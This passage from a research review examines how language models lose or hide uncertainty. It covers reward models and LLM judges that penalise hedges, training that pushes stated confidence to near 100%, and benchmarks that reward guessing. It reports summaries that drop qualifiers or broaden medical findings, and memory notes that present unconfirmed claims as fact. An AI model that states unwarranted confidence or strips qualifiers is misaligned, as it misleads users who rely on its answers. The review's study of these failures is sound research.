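But the vague answers in this study claim less without expressing any doubt. The rewriting prompt called for a broad overview that touches on many aspects of the topic without explaining any of them. In one of the paper's examples, the specific answer says that regular exercise reduces visceral fat and thereby lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one says, with equal certainty, that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

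A hedge lowers the certainty of a claim without changing its content, while vagueness weakens the content and can leave the certainty unchanged. For example, "The bridge probably opened in 1931" is hedged but specific, and "The bridge has a long and varied history" is vague but unhedged. The two findings are compatible because a scorer that rewards answers for sounding sure and covering a lot of ground would favor the second sentence on both counts.

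The figure for vagueness also comes from a narrow test of 100 questions about research on language processing, where readers usually want detail. Three of the researchers supplied the human judgments themselves. The bias was fairly easy to reduce, as further training on examples in which the vague answer was rejected lowered the reward models' preference for vagueness by about 30 points. Fein and colleagues didn't try the equivalent for hedges, training on pairs where a hedged wrong answer is preferred to an unhedged wrong one.

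### Language models as judges

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, to compare systems and to produce preference data. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them on two tasks. In the first, the judge was given a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. In the second, it chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. GPT-4o added common hedges and strengtheners to the answers, and people checked the results. The table shows how often the judges reached the right verdict when the correct answer was plain and when it was hedged. The first task's figures are for answers by GPT-4.

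| Judge | Accepts a right answer: plain → hedged | Picks the right answer over a plain wrong one: plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

GPT-4o wrongly rejected many of the hedged answers even though it was given the reference answer, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the 19-point drop. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception on this task and accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged. Strengtheners also tended to lower the judges' ratings, but by much less. Plain answers usually scored highest, followed by strengthened and then hedged ones, as in the DeBERTa scores from *Relying on the Unreliable*.

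Some of the hedges here were also close to refusals. The phrases were sampled by how often models use them, and one of the most common was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which could reasonably make a judge hesitate to accept the answer that follows. Human judges, however, were about as accurate with hedges (87.0%) as with plain wording (87.3%) on a sample of 100 answers. They were checking correctness against reference answers, so the result shows that people can ignore a hedge when checking correctness, but not that they like hedged answers equally well.

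A penalty this large can reverse a comparison between two systems. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, they won only 22.8% of the time. Special prompts for the judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. All five judges date from 2023 or 2024, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so current models may penalize hedges less.

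## Whether post-training removes hedges from answers

If reward models penalize hedges, post-training should teach models to hedge less, provided that training moves the model toward higher-scoring answers and that this shift removes hedges from ordinary answers. Researchers have mostly tested these steps in separate experiments, some with hedging words and some with numbers. Even so, papers often treat the effect as settled. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, attributes overconfidence partly to reward models that reproduce human annotators' preference for confident answers.

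### Training on a biased reward model

The best evidence that training passes on the bias comes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which studies stated confidence rather than hedging words. The researchers took pairs of responses from RewardBench, in which one response is better than the other, and added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to each, with a random score of either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10. Reward models tended to give the same response a higher reward when its confidence score was high, even if it was the worse response in its pair. The bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score.

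Leng and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters before and after RLHF, and a Tulu 2 model with 7 billion before and after DPO. The models answered questions from six datasets and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. After this preference training, most ratings were near the top of the scale, whereas before it they were more spread out.

To test the cause, the researchers trained the fine-tuned Llama model with four versions of RLHF. In ordinary RLHF, none of the 20,480 training prompts asked for a confidence score. In the other three versions, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward could depend on the score the model gave. The table shows averages over the six datasets for answers without written reasoning, calculated from the paper's figures.

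| Training | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 94.1% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 95.2% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| RLHF with confidence scores, ordinary reward model | 99.7% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| RLHF with confidence scores, retrained reward model | 91.9% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| RLHF with confidence scores, adjusted reward | 86.9% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The paper doesn't report average stated confidence, so the first column estimates it by adding accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the average if the model was overconfident at every confidence level it stated. Otherwise, it is too high.

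Ordinary RLHF raised stated confidence by only about one point, and ECE fell on four of the six datasets because accuracy rose. The small effect on confidence makes sense, since the model gave no confidence scores during training for the reward model to favor. When training included these scores, the model's stated confidence rose to nearly 100%. On two datasets, AUROC was exactly 0.5 and ECE equaled the error rate, so the model almost certainly gave every answer a confidence score of 10.

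The retrained reward model provides the strongest causal evidence. Leng and colleagues trained it further on response pairs, using the loss

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(r(y_w, \text{high}) - r(y_w, \text{low})\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(r(y_l, \text{low}) - r(y_l, \text{high})\bigr),$$

where $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ is the worse one, and "high" and "low" are the added confidence scores. The loss is small if the reward model favors high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. RLHF with this reward model used the same prompts as the version that reached 99.7%, so the reward model must account for the drop to about 92%. The same comparison in Mistral-7B gives a drop from about 97% to 88%.

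The adjusted reward leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores:

$$r' = r + 2\,(r - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the final reward only when $r$ is above the average. For example, if the average is 1, an answer with $r = 2$ gets a final reward of 2.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.6 when it states 30%. An answer with $r = 0$ gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.4 at 30%.

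However, this rule doesn't reward accurate confidence. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so the best confidence to state is always an extreme. A model that predicts its answer is even slightly better than average maximizes its expected reward by stating 100%.

Both changes lowered the numbers but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, since AUROC stayed between 0.54 and 0.56. A version for DPO, in which the loss also covered confidence scores, did better. After further training of a Mistral-7B model on the same response pairs, average AUROC was 0.61 with this version and 0.54 with ordinary DPO.

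These experiments show that a biased reward model can raise the confidence a model states when asked, but not how it affects hedges in ordinary conversation, where users seldom request a score. A model could rate every answer 10 out of 10 when asked and still write "probably" in its replies. Fein and colleagues tested hedging words, but only on reward models, and they didn't train an assistant on the resulting scores.

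### Evidence from newer models

Some studies of newer models report related effects, though none repeats this experiment with hedging words. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model that checked its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO, while two versions trained with DPO flagged 44.7% and 46.3%. The training also made the models more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

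Overconfidence can also arise without human raters. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same data they had used for fine-tuning, but with DPO or reinforcement learning, its calibration got worse. In the DPO pairs, the preferred response was the training label, and the rejected one was a wrong label or, for trivia and school arithmetic, an empty string representing a failure to answer. These pairs didn't reflect anyone's taste in wording, although the empty strings did teach the model to prefer answering over giving no answer. Huang and colleagues likewise found that confident errors kept rising in the last step of Tülu 3's training, where a fixed rule checked the answers.

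Training doesn't always reduce expressions of doubt either. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compares word counts in solutions to competition mathematics problems before and after training by either reinforcement learning on checkable answers or self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Words that express uncertainty changed in frequency much more than other words, and training could make them more or less common. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning training can lead a model to express a lot of doubt in its trace.

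### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation based on how tests are scored rather than how raters feel about hedges. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 30% chance of being right about when the bridge opened, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

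A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8,$$

so the model should admit that it doesn't know. In general, suppose the test-maker wants answers only when the model is more than $t$ confident. The right penalty is $t/(1-t)$, because a guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

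which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but 2 corresponds to about 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with some made-up facts. A developer who picks the model with the best scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra hallucination tests could outweigh this incentive, so they propose that the main benchmarks' instructions state a confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could then adapt its answers to each threshold, and test-makers wouldn't have to agree on a single penalty.

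The paper's argument rests on mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, but training experiments also show that models abstain more when the reward favors it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for an answer that is correct or openly uncertain and 0 for a wrong one. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training with this reward. Afterward, it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Correct answers fell from about 22% of all questions to 18%, while wrong answers fell by much more.

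A model could maximize that reward by never answering, but a smaller reward for abstaining avoids this problem. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.25 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

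Right-or-wrong grading explains guessing better than it explains missing hedges. A grader who checks only the year gives "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge probably opened in 1931" the same mark, so this kind of grading doesn't reward a model for dropping the hedge. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging as another way to signal uncertainty but leave it out of their analysis.

Some graders penalize hedges, as GPT-4o did when it judged answers against a reference. A developer who relies on such a grader rewards models for dropping hedges, even though the test is supposed to measure only correctness.

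### Large differences between models

Current assistants differ greatly in how often they admit uncertainty on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which suggests that post-training doesn't always suppress such admissions. The test measures factual knowledge and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. One of its measures is the share of questions a model got wrong, instead of declining or giving a partial answer, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate, but it is easier to think of as a guessing rate. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 refusals has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%.

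In fall 2026, the guessing rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on an earlier version of the test. The different settings and questions may account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The guessing rate can also change quickly within one company's models. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92% at the same effort, though its accuracy was only 4 points lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in 2025, also on the earlier version. These comparisons show that post-training doesn't have to produce a high guessing rate, though they don't identify what the companies changed.

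The test also illustrates Kalai and colleagues' point about incentives. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it with a similar argument that grading without a penalty for errors encourages models and their developers to attempt every question. Its main score is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and this penalty changes which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly and its guessing rate was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its guessing rate implies an accuracy of about 59% and under 5% wrong answers.

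Companies may also choose to have their models answer more often. Yona and colleagues argue that developers are often unwilling to give up the correct answers that a cautious model would withhold. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, most leading models rarely refused to answer. A few refused often, and these gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones.

All these results concern whether a model answers at all. A wrong answer that begins with "probably" would presumably still count as wrong, so the guessing rate doesn't measure how often a model hedges.

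Findeis and colleagues compared the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released in April 2025 with a different, experimental version that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena. On their scale from −1 to 1, the Arena version was far more verbose (+0.97) and enthusiastic (+0.95) than the public one, but it admitted limitations or uncertainty only slightly less (−0.03).

If Meta tuned the Arena version to win votes, its training greatly changed the length and tone of answers but barely changed admissions of uncertainty. The comparison is limited because a trait that appears in few answers can't score far from zero on this scale. The public version had also been through post-training, which might already have removed many hedges.

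### Developers' rules and complaints of too much hedging

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly ask their models to be open about doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A sound reward model would put the four kinds of answer in the same order, but most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes the intended character of its Claude models, asks for calibrated confidence and openness about it. These documents are evidence of what the companies want, but they aren't evidence that training achieves it.

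The constitution also treats needless caveats as a fault, which reflects a common complaint that assistants hedge too much. That complaint is compatible with the evidence of overconfidence, because a model can attach disclaimers to advice it has no reason to doubt and still state a doubtful date without a hedge. Removing needless hedges can make the remaining ones more informative.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are doubtful. Before post-training, it hedges 20 of the doubtful answers and 20 of the others. Afterward, it hedges 18 of the doubtful answers and 2 of the others. Post-training has removed half of the hedges, but the share that mark a doubtful answer has risen from 50% to 90%, so someone who only counted hedges would mistake this improvement for a loss.

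The main evidence that hedges disappear comes from counts of hedges and strengtheners in GPT-3 and Llama 2 models before and after RLHF. These counts don't show whether the lost hedges were on doubtful answers. They also don't show that a reward model was responsible, because RLHF normally follows supervised fine-tuning. If the example answers in fine-tuning contain few hedges, a model will learn by imitation to leave them out before RLHF begins.

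### What remains untested

The evidence doesn't justify the claim that post-training systematically removes hedges. Reward models probably push some assistants to hedge less, because they penalize hedging heavily and their bias affects how much confidence assistants state. How much this affects ordinary answers is unknown, and the large differences between current models suggest that developers can counteract it. The claim that raters' dislike of hedges is the root cause has the weakest support, because the measured dislike is small and overconfidence also grows in training without raters.

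Researchers could settle much of this by training two copies of the same fine-tuned model on the same prompts, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model corrected to remove its penalty on hedges, for instance by Fein and colleagues' method. They would then ask both copies ordinary questions that don't mention confidence and count the hedges in the answers. They would also ask each question repeatedly to measure intrinsic confidence, and count hedges separately for doubtful and firm answers.

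If only the copy trained with the ordinary reward model stopped hedging its doubtful answers, the penalty would be the cause. If both copies stopped, the cause would be something else in the training. Testing the raters' role would require a third copy, with a reward model trained on people's choices between hedged and plain versions of the same answers.

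## Qualifiers dropped in summaries

An ordinary summary can lose uncertainty expressed in its source, just as a condensed reasoning trace can lose the model's own uncertainty. A medical paper or a doctor's note qualifies its claims with hedges such as "possible" and limits such as "over 26 weeks". Without these qualifiers, a claim sounds firmer or broader than it did in the source.

Measuring a model's confidence doesn't reveal that a summary has dropped a qualifier. Suppose an article says that a bridge probably opened in 1931, and a model summarizes it as "The bridge opened in 1931." The model's token confidence may be high, and ten more summaries may give the same year, because 1931 is the year in the article. The unqualified wording then matches the model's confidence but overstates the article's claim, and a reader can find the error only by checking the article.

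### One finding condensed twice

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The table paraphrases the trial's conclusion and a summary of it by Meta's Llama 3.3. The last row is a hypothetical summary of that summary.

| Version | Claim | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
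| Trial | In youths with type 2 diabetes, 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide once a week improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks, but had no effect on body mass index. | |
| First summary | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe way to control blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes. | The dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks, the past tense and the result for body mass index |
| Second summary | Dulaglutide is an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. | The age group and the outcome that improved |

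The first summary turns a result from one trial into a lasting property of the drug. It also adds the word "safe", which isn't in the trial's conclusion. The second summary extends the claim to adults and to the disease as a whole. None of the three versions contains a hedge such as "probably", so counting hedges would not detect the change.

### How often models broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals, and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

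- A generic claim describes a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective", when the study found this only in its participants.
- A change from past to present tense turns "was associated with" into "is associated with".
- A recommendation tells people what to do when the source only described a result.

The table shows how often a summary of a medical abstract contained at least one broad claim when the abstract contained none. The researchers tried a plain request, one that told the models to work step by step, and one that told them not to introduce any inaccuracies.

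| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

The opposite error, a summary narrower than its source, never exceeded 7%. These models are now old, but most of them did worse than the 2023 models that Peters and Chin-Yee also tested, so newer models don't necessarily make fewer of these errors.

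Asking for accuracy usually made broad claims more likely. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds that a summary contained one, although it lowered them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of something and then think of it more, but they didn't test that explanation. Another possibility is that the request led to more detailed summaries. A summary counted as broad if it contained even one broad claim, so summaries with more claims were more likely to count. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%.

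For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a broad claim. Because these are odds, broad claims were less than 4.85 times as common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have. Experts writing for doctors also set a high standard, and press officers might have done worse.

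The rates may exaggerate how misleading the summaries were. In the detailed counts for the older models, the number of overgeneralizing summaries always equals the number that switched from past to present tense. So the rates seem to depend mainly on tense, and changing "was" to "is" usually matters less than leaving out an age group or a dose. However, changes to generic wording were about as common as changes in tense.

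Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may drop qualifiers partly because raters prefer confident answers. Another explanation, from *Generics in science communication* (2026), is that models overrate generic claims. Models rated these claims higher than laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, whereas people disliked them.

### Doubt in clinical notes and video transcripts

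Summaries also lose explicit expressions of doubt. Du, Lu and Qu tested this in *Possible or Definite?* (2026), using 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 findings. A phrase next to each finding marked it with one of five levels of certainty, including "probable", "possible" and "unclear". Three models then wrote summaries for a clinician taking over the patient's care.

The summaries mentioned only 50% to 55% of the findings. Of these, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, 38% to 42% became definite statements, and about 2% became more doubtful. When the prompt told the models to preserve hedged statements, 56% to 63% kept their level of certainty. Losses were greater when the models rewrote documents for patients, who are less able to notice that something is missing.

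These figures include more than lost doubt, because about a third of the findings were plain negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia". They also rely on a program that extracted the findings, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. The models' ability to recognize doubt doesn't seem to be the main problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three, identified the right level 78% of the time when asked directly.

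Repeated summarizing could remove most of the remaining qualifiers. If each round preserved the level of certainty for 45% of findings, and the losses were independent, about 20% of findings would keep their original level after two rounds.

In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small model, Qwen2-7B, to summarize transcripts of 74 long Japanese videos about health. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "I feel that" became less common in the summaries. Formal ones such as "it is considered that" became more common, but hedging still fell overall. Some of the lost words may not have expressed doubt, since the list of hedges included the Japanese equivalent of "kind of", which is often a filler in speech. Words that express certainty also became less common, so the summaries didn't simply sound more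 certain.

Another model then judged whether each video was medically sound. It accepted 1 of the 64 misleading videos when given full transcripts and 32 when given summaries. It also accepted more of the sound videos (8 of 10 instead of 4), so the summaries made it more likely to accept videos in general. Wake and colleagues suggest that the summaries seemed more coherent and authoritative, partly because they used more institutional and technical terms. The experiment doesn't show how much the missing hedges contributed.

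### Sources that already overstate their findings

Even a faithful summary can mislead if its source is overconfident. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with their sources but didn't check whether the sources' claims were justified. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a broad claim, compared with 20 of the medical abstracts.

Claims may also be stronger in a paper's abstract than in its full text. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference. This matters because an assistant may be able to read only the abstract of a paywalled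 paper. The ratings come from a single model, and Thelwall didn't compare them with human ratings, arguing that a model's interpretation of the text is what matters here.

Machine learning abstracts also contain fewer hedging words than they used to. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared papers from four conferences before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The frequency of ten hedging words, including "may" and "suggest", fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. For abstracts of average length, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed about the same.

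Jang and colleagues consider the decline in hedging consistent with language models removing cautious wording. They argue that a change in research norms should have made assertive words more common too. But authors could have started hedging less without asserting more. The study didn't identify which authors had used a language model, and it didn't control for topic or paper length. The decline appeared at both conferences that had papers from before and after the release, so a change in the mix of conferences can't explain it.

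Language models could account for the whole decline only if their effect were very large. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If those abstracts would otherwise have contained as many hedges, on average, as the rest, removing every hedge from them would reduce the total by only 22.5%. Either the share of modified abstracts was higher at these conferences or something else contributed. Thelwall also cites a study that found that hedging in the journal *Science* declined between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

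### Hand-offs between agents

Uncertainty can also be lost when software agents, which use language models to carry out multi-step tasks, pass results to one another. For example, an agent filling in an "opening year" field for a second agent enters 1931 whether it is 55% or 99% sure.

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the second agent can then trust the result too much because it arrives in a clean format. They call this "confidence laundering". The paper is mostly an argument, but in one experiment, passing on a signal of uncertainty made the receiving model less overconfident in every case tested.

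Shi and colleagues doubt that a single confidence score is enough, because it doesn't show why the model is uncertain. An agent might need to ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, but search again if the evidence is weak. They propose passing on information from the first model's activations, though people would find this harder to interpret than a score.

### Condensed memory

Many assistants condense past conversations into short notes for later use. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, calls this consolidation and warns that it can drop exceptions. The notes can also leave out who made a claim. For instance, if a document says the user lives in Seattle, the note may read "The user lives in Seattle", as if the user had confirmed it.

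*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of writing notes with seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the notes kept 26% of the claims that the user hadn't confirmed, and about two-thirds of those appeared more authoritative than their source justified. This error occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one stored none of the unconfirmed claims.

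More detailed instructions prevented most of these errors. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep a particular claim, the notes overstated its authority in 55.8% of cases. When the researchers also told the models to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed, this fell to 9.9%. The notes kept the claim about equally often under both instructions.

Hedges disappear in a similar way. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports that two memory products rewrote a hedged remark as plain fact in all five phrasings tested, while a system that stored conversations word for word kept the hedge. In another test, the products stored a remark that someone had become an administrator but were not given the update that this had changed. A model relying on the notes then wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other.

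The five models Kwon tested were much less likely to act on a note containing "probably" than on a plain statement, but four of them treated "reportedly" just like a plain statement. Telling the note-writing model to preserve the speaker's degree of certainty reduced wrong approvals from 45% to 10%. The tests were small and artificial, so the rates may not apply to real use.

Prompts that named the qualifiers to keep reduced the loss in all three studies that used them, while Peters and Chin-Yee's general request for accuracy usually made the loss worse. Specific instructions may therefore work better, although none of the studies compared the two approaches on the same task.

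### Going back to the source

Much less evidence exists on search summaries and research reports. Peters and Chin-Yee cite BBC research from 2025 in which assistants misrepresented news in 15% (ChatGPT) to 34% (Gemini) of cases. These figures also include errors other than dropped qualifiers. No one seems to have measured the loss of qualifiers in long research reports, where an assistant may summarize its sources and then condense those summaries.

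Dropped qualifiers are in one respect easier to detect than the other losses. The qualifier is in the source text, so a developer can check whether the summary kept it without knowing whether the claim is true. Readers can do the same if the summary links to the relevant passage, but checking takes some of the time the summary was meant to save. A note in an assistant's memory can be checked this way only if the system also keeps the original conversation.

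## What the interface shows and what readers conclude

Uncertainty can still be lost after the model has finished writing. The interface may not display it, or the reader may misread or ignore it. A developer can fix the interface directly, but people may still trust the wrong answers even when the display is accurate.

### What products show now

The major chat products warn users that the model can make mistakes, as Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. The warning is the same for a fact the model has learned well and for a guess, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-FACETS* that they know of no standard web interface that shows token probabilities in a form non-experts can use. They built one, but for people who audit models.

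Companies that build products on someone else's model can display token confidence only if the provider releases the probabilities. OpenAI's newer models mostly don't provide them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra doesn't support them. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop the request for probabilities whenever a model reasons before answering. Of the four GPT-6 models it discusses, only GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning turned off.

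In July 2025, Google began offering the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Developers have since reported losing them. A post on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message stating that two Gemini 3 previews don't support the feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user, J_Kvt, reports getting no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. These user reports predate Gemini 4, so they are weak evidence of Google's current policy.

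For reasoning models, this restriction may matter less than it seems. Welch and colleagues found that the final answer's token probabilities carry little information once the model has reached an answer in its trace. Developers can still ask a question several times and measure agreement, but they pay for every extra answer.

### What readers infer from ordinary answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The participants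 didn't see the models' confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that the readers' estimates had a much higher calibration error (ECE) than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap arose mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

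The choice of questions probably widened the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions spread fairly evenly over the models' confidence levels, so low-confidence answers were more common than in ordinary use. A reader who expected a model to be as accurate as usual would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the readers' low AUROC, which depends only on how they ranked the answers.

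In a second experiment with 179 people, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. Their confidence also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies of about nine words that gave only the model's answer and its stated confidence.

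Those figures are low partly because the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. Each question appeared with every kind of wording, shown to different people. To estimate the effect of matched wording, the researchers kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low model confidence. Among these responses, both gaps narrowed. Much of the original loss therefore came from the displayed text, since readers could use the information once the text contained it. But no participant used an assistant whose hedges were consistently reliable, so the study doesn't show whether people would learn to trust one.

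Participants' estimates improved when the wording matched the model's confidence, but the answers they gave after each multiple-choice question were no more accurate. This isn't surprising, because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal which of the other three options is right. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is more likely to help people who can look up the answer or decline to give one.

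### How a word gets its shade

Villavicencio and colleagues gave participants a way to check answers and compared several displays of uncertainty. The most detailed one shaded each word red, with a darker shade for greater uncertainty. A word's uncertainty is one minus its token confidence, the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives the single token "1931" a probability of 0.55, the year has an uncertainty of 0.45. When a word has several tokens, the averaging can hide one token's low probability. For example, a surname whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99 has an uncertainty of only 0.24.

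A word's shade, like the token confidence of a whole answer, also depends on how many wordings were possible. Suppose that after "The bridge" the model gives "opened" a probability of 40% and divides the rest between "was", as in "was completed", and "first", as in "first carried traffic". "Opened" then has an uncertainty of 0.60 and looks more doubtful than the year, even if all three sentences would give the same date. Unlike semantic entropy, the shade doesn't distinguish alternative wordings from alternative facts.

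### One set of answers, four displays

The 192 participants were in the United States. Most had a university degree, and none had a medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before making a yes-or-no decision.

The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each display. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the shaded words.

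| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

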